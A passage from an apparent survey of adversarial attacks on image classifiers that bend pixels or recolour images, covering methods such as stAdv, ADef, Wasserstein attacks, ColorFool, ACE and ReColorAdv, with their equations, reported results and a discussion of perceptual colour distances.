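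Xiao and colleagues interpret the clustering of flow fields at edges as a sign that edges are important to the networks' classifications. That may be true, but the grey-level example suggests a simpler reason. Displacing a pixel inside a plain area doesn't change the image, so the gradient there is zero and the attack doesn't displace pixels there. Flow fields would therefore cluster at edges for any classifier, even one that gave edges no special weight.

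### What the smoothness penalty leaves free

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ measures only differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. If every pixel moves ten pixels to the left, all the differences are zero and so is the penalty. If one pixel moves by a quarter of a pixel while its four neighbours stay put, each of the four pairs contributes 0.25 and is counted twice, so the penalty is 2. A large shift of the whole image therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a tiny movement of one pixel, even though shifts alone can fool a classifier, as the grid searches of Engstrom and colleagues showed. Judging by where its displacements gather, stAdv seems to make little use of whole-image shifts in practice, but nothing in the objective prevents them.

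The penalty also discourages creases less than a reader might expect from the word "smooth". It adds up distances rather than their squares, so it restrains the total amount of relative movement, and a jump of one pixel between two columns adds as much to the penalty as a drift of one pixel spread over ten columns. Because it is a penalty and not a limit, an image that is harder to attack ends up with a larger deformation. A 99% success rate under stAdv is therefore not equivalent to 1% robust accuracy under PGD, which refers to a stated set of permitted images.

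A cap on displacement counts a uniform shift at its full size and gives the threat model a definite boundary. But a cap alone lets neighbouring pixels move independently within it, which can look like noise along every edge. Later attacks use a cap, a smoothness constraint, or both.

### ADef: repeated linear approximations

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) worked on the same problem independently and published their attack in *ADef* shortly after stAdv appeared. ADef computes the deformation in a few direct steps, whereas stAdv uses a solver to optimise one large objective.

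Let $h(x) = z_k(x) - z_y(x)$ be the score of a rival label $k$ minus that of the correct label $y$. It is negative while the classifier is right, and the attacker wants to bring it up to zero. For small displacements, $h$ changes almost linearly with the field, at a rate that has a simple form at each pixel $(s,t)$. Up to a constant,

$$D(s,t) = \nabla h(x)_{s,t} \cdot \nabla x_{s,t}.$$

The first factor is how much the scores respond to a change in the pixel's value. The second is how steeply the image itself varies there. Their product is zero in a plain area however sensitive the classifier may be, which is the mathematical form of the point about edges. If the linear approximation were exact, the smallest field (in the least-squares sense) that brings $h$ to zero would be

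$$w(s,t) = \frac{-h(x)}{\sum |D|^2} \, D(s,t).$$

The approximation isn't exact, so the attacker bends the image by $w$, computes a new approximation from the bent image, and repeats until the label changes. At each step, ADef can compare several other labels and choose the one that needs the smallest displacement. It also smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, using a version of the formula that still solves the linear equation after the blur.

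Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels in total. ADef fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, on 98.94% of the photographs it had classified correctly, and a 101-layer ResNet on 99.78%. The attack took about four steps per image, and the pixel that moved furthest shifted 0.6 pixels on average, or about a fifth of a percent of the image's width. For Inception-v3, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual limit of 8/255, so these images lie well outside the $l_\infty$ ball even though they look almost unchanged.

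On MNIST, success was also above 99%, with an average largest displacement of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels. This is about 4% of the width of a digit image, so the same 3-pixel cap is far looser there. A few digits also began to resemble the wrong class. The top of one "4", for instance, curled over towards a "9", and a person might also be unsure which digit it was.

The width of the blur on the field makes a large difference. The table shows results for Inception-v3.

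| Standard deviation of the blur (pixels) | Success within 3 pixels (%) | Average largest displacement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no blur) | 99.1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.9 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.9 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.5 | 1.17 |

The smoother and more natural-looking the deformation, the further the pixels have to move and the more often the attack fails. Much of these attacks' success therefore comes from fine, local distortions rather than changes of shape. The last row probably understates how well smooth bending works, though. Alaifari and colleagues point out that a very smooth field can exceed 3 pixels without visible harm, so the cap rejects some deformations that a viewer would accept.

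### Moving pixel mass at a cost

A different way to limit spatial changes is to put a price on movement itself. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat the brightness of each pixel as a heap of sand. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least total work needed to rearrange the heaps of one into those of the other. With both images scaled so that their values sum to 1, it is

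$$d_W(x, y) = \min_{\Pi \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = y_j,$$

where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two.

Wasserstein distance and the $l_\infty$ norm rank the following two changes in opposite orders. Moving a bright bar one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, although it changes some pixel values by the maximum amount. Turning the whole picture slightly greyer is a small change in $l_\infty$ but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move across the image. Unlike a flow field, the Wasserstein attack can split one pixel's brightness among several neighbours or combine several pixels' brightness in one, and it has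 no smoothness requirement.

The attack is PGD with a new projection step, which is hard to compute because $\Pi$ has over a million entries even for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. To make it manageable, Wong and colleagues let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 window, so at most two pixels horizontally or vertically. They also added an entropy term, which allows a fast approximate solution by Sinkhorn iteration, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the required sums. At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, and a radius of 0.01 was enough to fool it on a quarter of the images.

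Later work found this version to be flawed as a threat model and weak as an attack. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) noticed that scaling both images to sum to 1 discards overall brightness, so dimming an image adds no distance. When they divided every value in the MNIST test images by 30, a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them, all at a distance of zero. Their corrected threat model keeps total brightness fixed. They also found that clipping values to the valid range after the projection, which is harmless in an $l_p$ attack, can push an image back outside the Wasserstein ball.

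The weakness mattered more. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measured the exact distances of images produced by the approximate projection and found them well short of the limit. Hu and colleagues took larger steps and followed the gradient instead of its sign. At a radius of about 0.1, the CIFAR-10 network trained against the 2019 attack kept 82% accuracy under that attack but only 20% under theirs.

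Wong and colleagues say that Wasserstein distance naturally covers rotation, shifting, scaling and distortion, but it does so only at a much larger radius than the one they attacked with. Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image shifted by 5% of its width and 0.8 for one rotated by 5 degrees. A ball of radius 0.1 excludes both and is full of small, unsystematic movements that no camera would produce. Hu and colleagues suggest also limiting the variance of the movements, which would favour coherent motion. As in stAdv, this limit would not penalise a uniform shift, though the shift would still count towards the Wasserstein distance. Hu and colleagues did not test the idea because the resulting set is not convex, which makes projection onto it much harder.

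### Bending only the colours

Bending an image can leave visible traces, such as a kink in a straight line. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of them by leaving brightness alone. The attack converts the image to YUV, a format with one channel for brightness (Y) and two for colour (U and V), applies a flow field to U and V, and puts the untouched Y channel back. The outlines stay in place while the colour shifts slightly beneath them, as in a badly aligned print. People notice lost detail less in colour than in brightness, which image and video compression has long relied on.

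Because the outlines are protected, Aydin and colleagues drop the smoothness penalty. In an optional version, they write the displacement field as $f = \tanh(f')$ and optimise $f'$, which keeps every displacement below one pixel in each direction without a projection step.

On CIFAR-10, the uncapped version fooled an undefended 50-layer ResNet on 98.1% of images and the capped version on 88.8%, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. The average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.009 for the uncapped version, 0.006 for the capped one and 0.021 for stAdv. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest noise that works, also scored 0.006 and fooled the network every time, so by this measure bending the colours was no less visible than well-chosen noise. On larger photographs, the capped version had a lower distance than that attack (0.008 against 0.013), but it reached the target on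 only 86.8% of them.

The attack moves the colour in an image, so it cannot change a black-and-white photograph. Aydin and colleagues excluded 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images because they had too little colour, and the success rates cover only the rest.

### Bending only the main object

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead restrict the bending to one area of the image. Their attack, *SSTA*, first runs a program that returns a mask of the most prominent object in a photograph. The flow field then acts only inside the mask. The attack starts with a small mask and a tight cap on the field, and enlarges both if it has not succeeded after a set number of steps. This growing cap replaces the smoothness penalty of stAdv. The restriction should weaken the attack little, since the most useful displacements already gather on the main object, and the results support this. SSTA fooled five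 ImageNet classifiers, two of them vision transformers, on 99.86% to 100% of images. stAdv reached 100% on all five, so the 2018 attack remained effective against transformers.

SSTA's average LPIPS distance was 0.004, against 0.0135 for chroma-shift and 0.16 for stAdv. The stAdv figure is doubtful because Aydin and colleagues had measured only 0.021 for it on photographs from the same competition dataset, while the two papers' figures for chroma-shift are much closer. The classifiers and image sizes differed, but the more likely cause is that stAdv has no built-in limit. The size of its deformations depends on the choice of $\tau$ and the stopping rule, so a newer attack can easily look subtle compared with a carelessly tuned stAdv.

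### Bending by queries alone

All the attacks so far need the classifier's gradients. *STBA*, by Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), needs only its output scores. It first splits the image in two with a slight blur: the blurred copy holds the broad areas of light and colour, and the remainder holds the fine detail, which is close to zero except near edges and texture. Only the fine detail bends. The attack then estimates a gradient by sampling:

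1. Draw a batch of random flow fields around the current best one.
2. Bend the fine detail with each, add the blurred copy back, and query the classifier.
3. Move the current field towards the random fields that lowered the loss and away from those that raised it.

The attack includes stAdv's smoothness penalty in its loss and also limits every displacement with a cap that grows as the attack proceeds.

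Against 16 undefended networks on four datasets, STBA succeeded on 95.9% to 100% of images with at most 1,000 queries per image, and on nearly all of them with 10,000. That is surprisingly few queries for an attack that has to choose thousands of displacements without a gradient. STBA usually beat the query-only noise attacks it was compared with, including Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack. However, the comparison favours STBA, because most of the noise attacks had to stay within an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.05, while STBA had a limit only on displacement. A small displacement at a sharp edge can change a pixel's value by several times 0.05.

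### Fewer control points

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) attacks software that recognises targets in radar images. Instead of giving every pixel its own displacement, it optimises the positions of a chosen set of control points. A thin-plate spline, a formula for bending an image smoothly, then determines how the rest of the image moves. This makes the deformation smooth without a separate penalty, and it makes the search smaller and more stable.

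*AutoFFS* (2026) uses the same idea to plan facial feminisation surgery rather than to attack a classifier. It moves a three-dimensional grid of control points until several classifiers all assign a scan of the face to the target class. The loss concentrates on the classifier furthest from assigning that class. One of the two smoothness penalties is the bending energy, the sum of squared second derivatives of the displacement. It leaves even more deformations unpenalised than stAdv's penalty does, since shifting, stretching and slanting all have second derivatives of zero. The deformation itself is the useful result here, and it helps the surgeon only if it is visible and anatomically plausible.

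A third use of bending is to aid noise attacks. An attacker who crafts noise on a substitute network can transform the image during the process so that the noise depends less on that particular network. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compared several such transformations with a 50-layer ResNet as the substitute. Changes of perspective, which have eight parameters, gave an average success rate of 80.7%. A spline with nine control points stayed below 75%, and a smoothed per-pixel field stayed below 70% even at its best strength. The paper attributes the lower rates to the bending of straight lines, which distorts the structure of objects and makes the gradients unreliable. So the flexibility that makes bending effective against one known classifier seems to be a drawback when the image must fool many.

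## Attacks by changing colours

An attacker can also leave every pixel in place and change its colour, often by far more than a noise limit allows. Viewers are used to such changes because the colours in a photograph depend on the light, the camera and any later editing, and many objects come in several colours. The picture stays recognisable as long as its colours change together. Colour attacks differ mainly in how strictly they require pixels to change together. The simplest adjusts two numbers for the whole picture, and the most flexible recolours it with a neural network.

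### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, convert the image to HSV. This format describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue components). They then add one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation:

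$$x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \text{clip}(x_S + \delta_S, 0, 1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V.$$

Hue wraps around because the colour wheel is a circle. Red lies at 0, green at 1/3 and blue at 2/3, so a hue shift of 1/3 turns a red car green and the grass beside it blue.

The attack makes up to 1,000 random tries and stops as soon as the label changes. The hue shift can take any value from the first try. Large saturation shifts leave the picture grey or garish, so the saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens with each try. The attacker needs only the classifier's label for each try, not its gradients.

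On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, a random change of hue alone, fooled the network on more than 14% of images. The attacker can adjust only two numbers and so has little control over which wrong label results, but targeted attacks still succeeded 35.4% of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong classes per image on average. In *ColorFool*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) reran the attack on larger photographs from ImageNet and changed the label that a 50-layer ResNet gave to 88.9% of them.

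Hosseini and Poovendran justify the method by shape bias, people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. Keeping the value channel fixed is meant to preserve the shapes, but it does so only roughly because value differs from perceived lightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, although yellow looks far lighter, so changing the hue can also change the visible pattern of light and dark.

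Hosseini and Poovendran's description of their images as "smooth and natural-looking" is too favourable, since Laidlaw and Feizi point to green skies and purple grass among the results of this and similar attacks. The images meet the standard that a person would still name the same object, but many are not plausible photographs. Researchers still use the attack as a baseline. For example, *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on human viewers, starts its colour experiments with it.

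A tint over the whole picture can be described by four numbers, three for the colour and one for its strength. *Adversarial Color Film* (2022) describes such an attack for use in the physical world, with a translucent coloured film. One of its experiments applied 27 fixed films, without any search, to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each film at an intensity of 0.4. Every film lowered the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet, and magenta lowered it the most, from about 86% to 49%. A stronger film fools the network more often but is also harder to hide.

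### Separate shifts for separate regions

Changing the hue of a whole picture makes faces and skies look wrong. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore propose ColorFool, an attack that treats the parts of a picture differently. It works in CIELAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L), one running from green to red (a) and one from blue to yellow (b).

1. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 150 kinds of region, divides the picture.
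2. For each region, the attack draws one random shift in a and one in b, and adds them to all the region's pixels. It leaves lightness alone.
3. It queries the classifier. If the label has not changed, it draws new shifts and tries again.

On try $n$ out of a maximum of $N$, it multiplies the shifts by $n/N$, so it tests small changes first.

ColorFool limits how it can recolour each region of an image according to what the region shows. People keep their exact colours. Vegetation can move only between green and yellow, and sky and water only between green and blue. Everything else can take on any colour, since a wall or a curtain could plausibly be purple. The goal is a plausible image, so there is no limit on its distance from the original.

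ColorFool changed the 50-layer ResNet's label on 91.7% of ImageNet photographs and 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Without the colour rules, the rates were 94.8% and 95.6%, so limiting colour changes to faces and skies has little effect on the success rate. However, the rules cover only four kinds of region, so ColorFool may turn a banana or a fire engine blue, even though people expect these objects to have particular colours.

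*Natural Color Fool* (2022) addresses that gap. Its attack uses a library of colour distributions to guide the colour changes, whereas ColorFool lets the unlisted regions take arbitrary colours. It also fine-tunes the result with the gradient of a substitute network, while ColorFool relies on random tries alone. Like ColorFool, it aims to keep the image plausible, and it does this mainly through the library.

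### A photo filter as an attack

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, attack with a colour curve of the kind found in photo-editing software. Their method, ACE, gives every red, green or blue value a new value read off a curve. The curve consists of $K$ straight pieces, and the parameter $\theta_k$ says how far it rises over piece $k$. A value $x$ that falls in piece $k$ becomes

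$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \theta_i + (Kx - (k-1))\,\theta_k, \qquad 0 \le \theta_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i \theta_i = 1.$$

If every $\theta_i$ equals $1/K$, the image doesn't change. With four pieces and $\theta = (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25)$, a value of 0.3 lies a fifth of the way along the second piece, so it becomes $0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.38$. Values above 0.5 stay the same. The curve always runs from 0 to 1 and never falls, so black stays black, white stays white, and the brighter of two values in a channel never becomes the darker one.

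ACE looks for the curve that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(F_\theta(x)) + \lambda \sum_i \left(\theta_i - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2,$$

where the first term falls as a wrong class gains on the correct one, and the second keeps the curve close to a straight line. Zhao and colleagues used 64 pieces, $\lambda = 5$ and up to 500 gradient steps. With $\lambda = 0$ the colours became unrealistic. ACE fooled four ImageNet networks on 98.3% to 99.9% of images and Inception-v3 on 93.2%. The aim is an image that looks like an ordinary edited photograph, so a visible difference from the original doesn't matter.

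Zhao and colleagues also tried random curves in place of gradient steps. These did worse even with many more tries, and adding pieces to the curve made random search weaker but gradient search stronger. For rotations and shifts, random search worked better than gradient search, probably because there are so few parameters. A few hundred random tries cover an angle and two shifts quite well, but they cover almost none of a space with 64 dimensions.

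Here, as in stAdv, a penalty has the drawback that it doesn't define a set of permitted images. A follow-up by Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, replaced the penalty with a cap. Its attack, AdvCF, keeps every parameter between $1/K$ and $\varepsilon/K$, then rescales the curve so that it still ends at 1. With $\varepsilon = 16$, the steepest part of the curve can be at most 16 times as steep as the flattest. This limit is loose, but it gives the threat model a definite boundary, which a researcher can widen step by step to measure how accuracy falls.

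AdvCF can also imitate a chosen style. Zhao and colleagues took two Instagram filters, Nashville and Toaster, and added a term to the loss that pulls the altered image towards the filtered one. The filters alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% for Nashville and 87.8% for Toaster, while the attacks in the same styles lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%. An ordinary retro look therefore reduces accuracy fairly little, and most of the drop comes from searching for a variant of it that fools the classifier.

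Zhao and colleagues want people to be able to share photographs without letting software infer where they were taken. The attractive look helps because people would rather post an appealing picture than a noisy one. AdvCF fooled four scene classifiers at least 98% of the time on photographs of 60 kinds of privacy-sensitive scene when it had access to the classifiers' gradients.

*ALA* (2022) applies a rising curve to lightness, so it imitates a change in exposure rather than colour. Like ACE, it uses gradients. One version of its filter acts only on a middle range of lightness values, such as 2/8 to 6/8.

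### ReColorAdv: one function for all colours

ACE changes the red, green and blue channels separately. A pure red pixel and a pure yellow one have the same red component, so ACE has to give both the same new red value. ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in 2019, removes this restriction by applying one function $f$ to each pixel's whole colour. Pixel $x_i$ becomes $f(x_i)$, so the attacker can make reds darker while making yellows lighter.

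Laidlaw and Feizi make $f$ something a computer can optimise by laying a lattice of points $g_1, \dots, g_m$ over the colour space and letting the attacker choose a new colour $\theta_j$ for each. Most pixels have colours between lattice points, so the attack computes their new colours by trilinear interpolation. This works like the bilinear interpolation in stAdv but averages the new colours at the eight corners of the surrounding cell.

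Two constraints hold the function in check. The first is a cap on how far each lattice colour can move along each axis, $|\theta_{j,c} - g_{j,c}| \le \varepsilon_c$ for $c = 1, 2, 3$. A pixel's displacement is a weighted average of its corners' displacements, so the same cap applies to every pixel. The second is a smoothness penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(f) = \sum_j \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(j)} \left\| (\theta_j - g_j) - (\theta_k - g_k) \right\|_2,$$

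where $\mathcal{N}(j)$ contains the lattice neighbours of point $j$. It has the same form as the penalty in stAdv, but the neighbours here are similar colours, wherever in the picture they occur. If greens become lighter, yellow-greens should too. A uniform shift of all colours adds nothing to this penalty, just as a uniform shift of all pixels adds nothing to stAdv's, but here the cap limits it.

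The attacker minimises

$$\max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i, \; 0\right) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(f)$$

by PGD. (Laidlaw and Feizi print the two scores in the first term the other way round, which would reward correct labels.) One round has four parts:

1. Recolour every pixel by interpolation in the current lattice.
2. Convert the result to RGB if necessary, and run the classifier on it.
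3. Compute the gradient of both terms with respect to the lattice colours and take a small step that lowers the total.
4. Clip any lattice colour that has moved beyond the cap.

After 300 rounds, the attack returns the image from the round with the lowest loss.

### Why a shared function preserves shapes

The function $f$ depends only on a pixel's colour, so pixels that have the same colour in the original also match in the altered image. It can't create an outline inside an evenly coloured area, because an outline is a line along which colour changes. It also shifts the shades of a curved surface by similar amounts, so the shading still suggests the same shape. Noise can change each pixel separately, so it has to be much fainter to avoid disrupting outlines and shading.

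The guarantee doesn't ensure that different colours stay different, so $f$ could in principle give an object and its background the same colour and erase the edge between them. The cap allows this only for colours that were already close, and the smoothness penalty discourages it.

Few pixels in a photograph have exactly the same colour, so the rule that equal colours must change equally would not constrain the attack much by itself. ReColorAdv has more adjustable numbers than a noise attack on a small image. In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi use 25 lattice points along each axis, which makes 15,625 colours and nearly 47,000 adjustable numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and at most 1,024 different colours. Pixels of similar colour still change in similar ways because they share lattice corners and the penalty discourages neighbouring corners from shifting differently.

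The resolution of the lattice matters for the same reason. With many lightness levels, the attack sometimes coloured the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore use only 16 levels for lightness, compared with 32 for each colour axis. They work in CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness (L) from colour (U and V) and in which distance roughly matches visible difference.

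### Settings and results on undefended networks

In RGB, the cap is 0.1 per channel, or about 25 of the 255 steps, three times the usual noise limit. In CIELUV, it is 0.06 on each axis after scaling to the range from 0 to 1. Laidlaw and Feizi say this allows a change of 6 units in L and 3 in U and V, and that they chose these limits because changes in lightness are less noticeable. But 0.06 comes to 12 units in U and V under their scaling formula. Either the stated limit or the formula must be wrong, so anyone reproducing the attack should check the code. The smoothness weight $\lambda$ is 0.05 throughout.

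ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of an undefended 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0% when it changed colours in CIELUV, and to 5.9% in RGB. In the same experiment, noise with an $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0.0% and stAdv reduced it to 0.9%, so ReColorAdv was the weakest of the three attacks, though not by much. The CIELUV version also looked better than the RGB version, which left bright green patches in some pictures. Unlike the changes made by ColorFool and ACE, ReColorAdv's changes are meant to be imperceptible.

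Laidlaw and Feizi also tried giving each CIELUV channel its own function. The network kept 8.4% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for the joint function in the same comparison, so the freedom to treat whole colours differently does help the attacker. Accuracy fell to 2.1% in a modified HSV space and 2.6% in YPbPr, a format designed for video signals. They still preferred CIELUV because the other spaces don't represent visible differences accurately. The same cap also allows different amounts of change in different colour spaces, so these figures don't show that one space is inherently more dangerous.

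The attack is less effective on photographs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with a cap of 16/255, close to the original CIELUV setting, it fooled Inception-v3 on 79.3% of 1,000 images. A cap of 51/255 and a larger step size raised this to 89.2%.

### Combining colour changes with noise and bending

Nothing prevents an attacker from recolouring an image and adding noise as well. Laidlaw and Feizi apply the attacks one after another to the same image, for instance

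$$\tilde{x} = f(x) + \delta,$$

and optimise the lattice colours and the noise at the same time, with each attack keeping its own limit. They add stAdv in the same way, as a flow field that the attacker optimises together with the rest. Running the attacks separately and keeping the better result would be weaker, because a colour change that fails alone may still bring the image close enough to a wrong class for faint noise to finish the job.

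Combining attacks gains almost nothing against the undefended ResNet. ReColorAdv with stAdv left 0.8% accuracy, compared with 0.9% for stAdv alone, and noise left 0.0% both alone and in every combination. Combinations also need more computation, since the attacker has more numbers to optimise. With 100 rounds instead of 300, ReColorAdv with stAdv left 1.6%. Combining attacks helps far more against noise-trained networks.

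Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining the two attacks can produce images that neither could produce alone. Their Theorem 1 covers greyscale images and a recolouring that multiplies every pixel by the same number $c$ between $1 - \varepsilon_2$ and $1 + \varepsilon_2$. The noise can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon_1$, which is smaller than $\varepsilon_2$. The theorem applies to images with at least one pixel brighter than $\varepsilon_1 / \varepsilon_2$.

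A two-pixel image illustrates the argument. Let $\varepsilon_1 = 0.03$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, and let the image be $(0.5, 0.8)$. The second pixel is brighter than $0.03/0.1 = 0.3$, as required. Darkening the image by 10% gives $(0.45, 0.72)$, and then adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives $(0.48, 0.72)$.

Neither noise nor darkening alone can produce this image. The second pixel has changed by 0.08, which exceeds the noise limit of 0.03. Darkening would scale both pixels by the same factor, but the first has kept 96% of its brightness and the second 90%.

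The general proof follows the same steps. For an image $(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_2 > \varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2$, take

$$\tilde{x} = \left((1 - \varepsilon_2)x_1 + \varepsilon_1, \; (1 - \varepsilon_2)x_2\right).$$

The combined attack reaches this image with $c = 1 - \varepsilon_2$ and noise of $\varepsilon_1$ on the first pixel. Noise alone would have to change the second pixel by $-\varepsilon_2 x_2$, which is larger in size than $\varepsilon_1$. Recolouring alone would need $c = 1 - \varepsilon_2$ to match the second pixel, which would leave the first pixel $\varepsilon_1$ too dark. The combined attack can also produce every image that noise or recolouring can produce alone, by setting $c = 1$ or the noise to zero, so its set of images is strictly larger. The same argument holds for images with more pixels.

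Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for a set of starting images, but their proof covers only one. With many starting images, noise on a different one might produce the same result. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the extra images fool a classifier, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Repainting with a colourisation network

The attack with the most free parameters is cAdv, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019). It discards the colours of a photograph, keeps the lightness channel $X_L$ of CIELAB, and has a neural network colour the picture again. The network $C$ has learned from a large collection of photographs which colours usually go where. It also accepts hints: a mask $M$ marks a few positions, and $X_{ab}$ gives the colours there, initially those of the original. One version of cAdv uses gradients to adjust the hints and the mask,

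$$\min_{M, \, X_{ab}} \; J\left(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)), \, t\right),$$

where $F$ is the classifier under attack, $t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $J$ the cross-entropy loss. Another version adjusts the weights of the colourisation network itself, separately for each picture, and can produce larger and stranger colour changes.

cAdv does not cap the colour change. The fixed lightness keeps the outlines in place, and the network's training favours realistic colours. For each pixel, the network gives a probability for each possible colour, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain it is. cAdv groups the pixels into eight clusters by colour and takes its hints from the clusters with low entropy, where only a few colours would look right. Those areas tend to keep their colours, so the changes go to areas where many colours would be plausible. ColorFool also aims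 for a plausible image, but it relies on four hand-written rules, while cAdv learns from data which colours are safe to change.

The resulting colours give some idea of what classifiers respond to. cAdv tinted a whole image green to make it pass for a golf cart, and most photographs of golf carts do contain a lot of grass. It added blue tones to a car to get it labelled as a tench, a freshwater fish. The paper also reports patches in which colour changes but lightness doesn't. Most colour changes in natural images occur along edges, so the paper suggests that ImageNet classifiers were probably never trained on such patches. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper's examples don't test it.

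### The colour attacks side by side

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because a colour attack can nearly always succeed more often by making a larger change. In their AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues therefore tuned four attacks until they had similar success rates against networks they could not access. They then measured how often each attack fooled Inception-v3, the network used to create the altered images. They also showed people an original image above two altered versions and asked which version they would find more acceptable to share on social media.

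| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 (%) | Seconds per image | Chosen over ColorFool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 93.0 | 15 | 74.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0 | 15 | 69.7 |
| AdvCF | 88.7 | 12 | 60.1 |
| ColorFool | 60.2 | 40 | – |

ColorFool is at a disadvantage in the first column because it doesn't use gradients. Its low rank among viewers matters more, since it was designed to look natural. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues had reported that its images scored at least as high as the originals on an automatic measure of image quality. But Zhao and colleagues found unrealistic colours in its images on objects outside the four protected categories, and visible seams where the segmentation was imprecise.

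The viewers' choices also contradicted the first ACE paper, in which Zhao and colleagues had judged from examples that ACE gave better-looking images than ReColorAdv or cAdv. In the later study, people chose ReColorAdv over AdvCF 67.1% of the time and cAdv over AdvCF 68.0% of the time. AdvCF's filter doesn't take image content into account, so, as expected, how well it did depended on whether its colours happened to suit the objects. Viewers preferred ReColorAdv even though the tuning had raised its cap to 0.18, three times the original setting, which made the changes visible. Zhao and colleagues compare the results to faded photographs.

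All these attacks go far beyond the usual noise limit. In the first ACE paper, the largest change to any pixel value was about 46 of 255 levels for ACE, 64 for ReColorAdv with the smaller cap and 116 for cAdv. The changes also have a different structure from noise. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared their spatial frequencies, meaning how quickly the change varies from one pixel to the next. Bounded noise varied mostly over short distances, while ACE produced gradual, consistent shifts across the picture.

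Xie and colleagues still use ACE as their colour attack, six years after its publication, and list ALA and the later RetouchUAA among its successors. Reusing an old attack makes results easier to compare over time, but a defence that withstands ACE's 64-piece tone curve may still fail against ReColorAdv, which can move each region of the colour space in its own direction.

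## Measures of how different two images look

The attacks described so far limit noise in brightness levels, bending in pixels of movement, and recolouring by distance in a colour space. Comparing a recoloured image with a noisy one requires a single number that rises as two images look more different. No known formula does this well for every kind of edit. Each common measure rises sharply for some edits and barely changes for others, so the same attack can seem subtle or crude depending on which measure a paper reports.

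### Distance in CIELAB and CIELUV

The distance between two colours in RGB is a poor guide to how different they look. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) remeasures 2,000 random pairs of colours, each pair exactly 30 apart in RGB, in CIELAB. The CIELAB distances range from 3.0 to 38.1, with a median of 17.3.

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) recommended CIELAB and CIELUV in 1976. Both start from three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which are weighted sums of the red, green and blue light in a colour. $Y$ stands for its brightness. With the subscript $n$ for the values of a reference white, CIELAB is

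$$L^* = 116 f(Y/Y_n) - 16, \quad a^* = 500\left[f(X/X_n) - f(Y/Y_n)\right], \quad b^* = 200\left[f(Y/Y_n) - f(Z/Z_n)\right],$$

where $f$ is the cube root, except for very dark colours. Because of the cube root, a given amount of extra light counts for more in a dark colour than in a bright one, which roughly matches human vision.

CIELUV has the same lightness $L^*$ but different colour coordinates, $u^* = 13L^*(u' - u'_n)$ and $v^* = 13L^*(v' - v'_n)$, where $u'$ and $v'$ describe the colour independently of its brightness. Multiplying by $L^*$ shrinks colour differences between dark pixels. In either space, the colour difference is the straight-line distance, for instance

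$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

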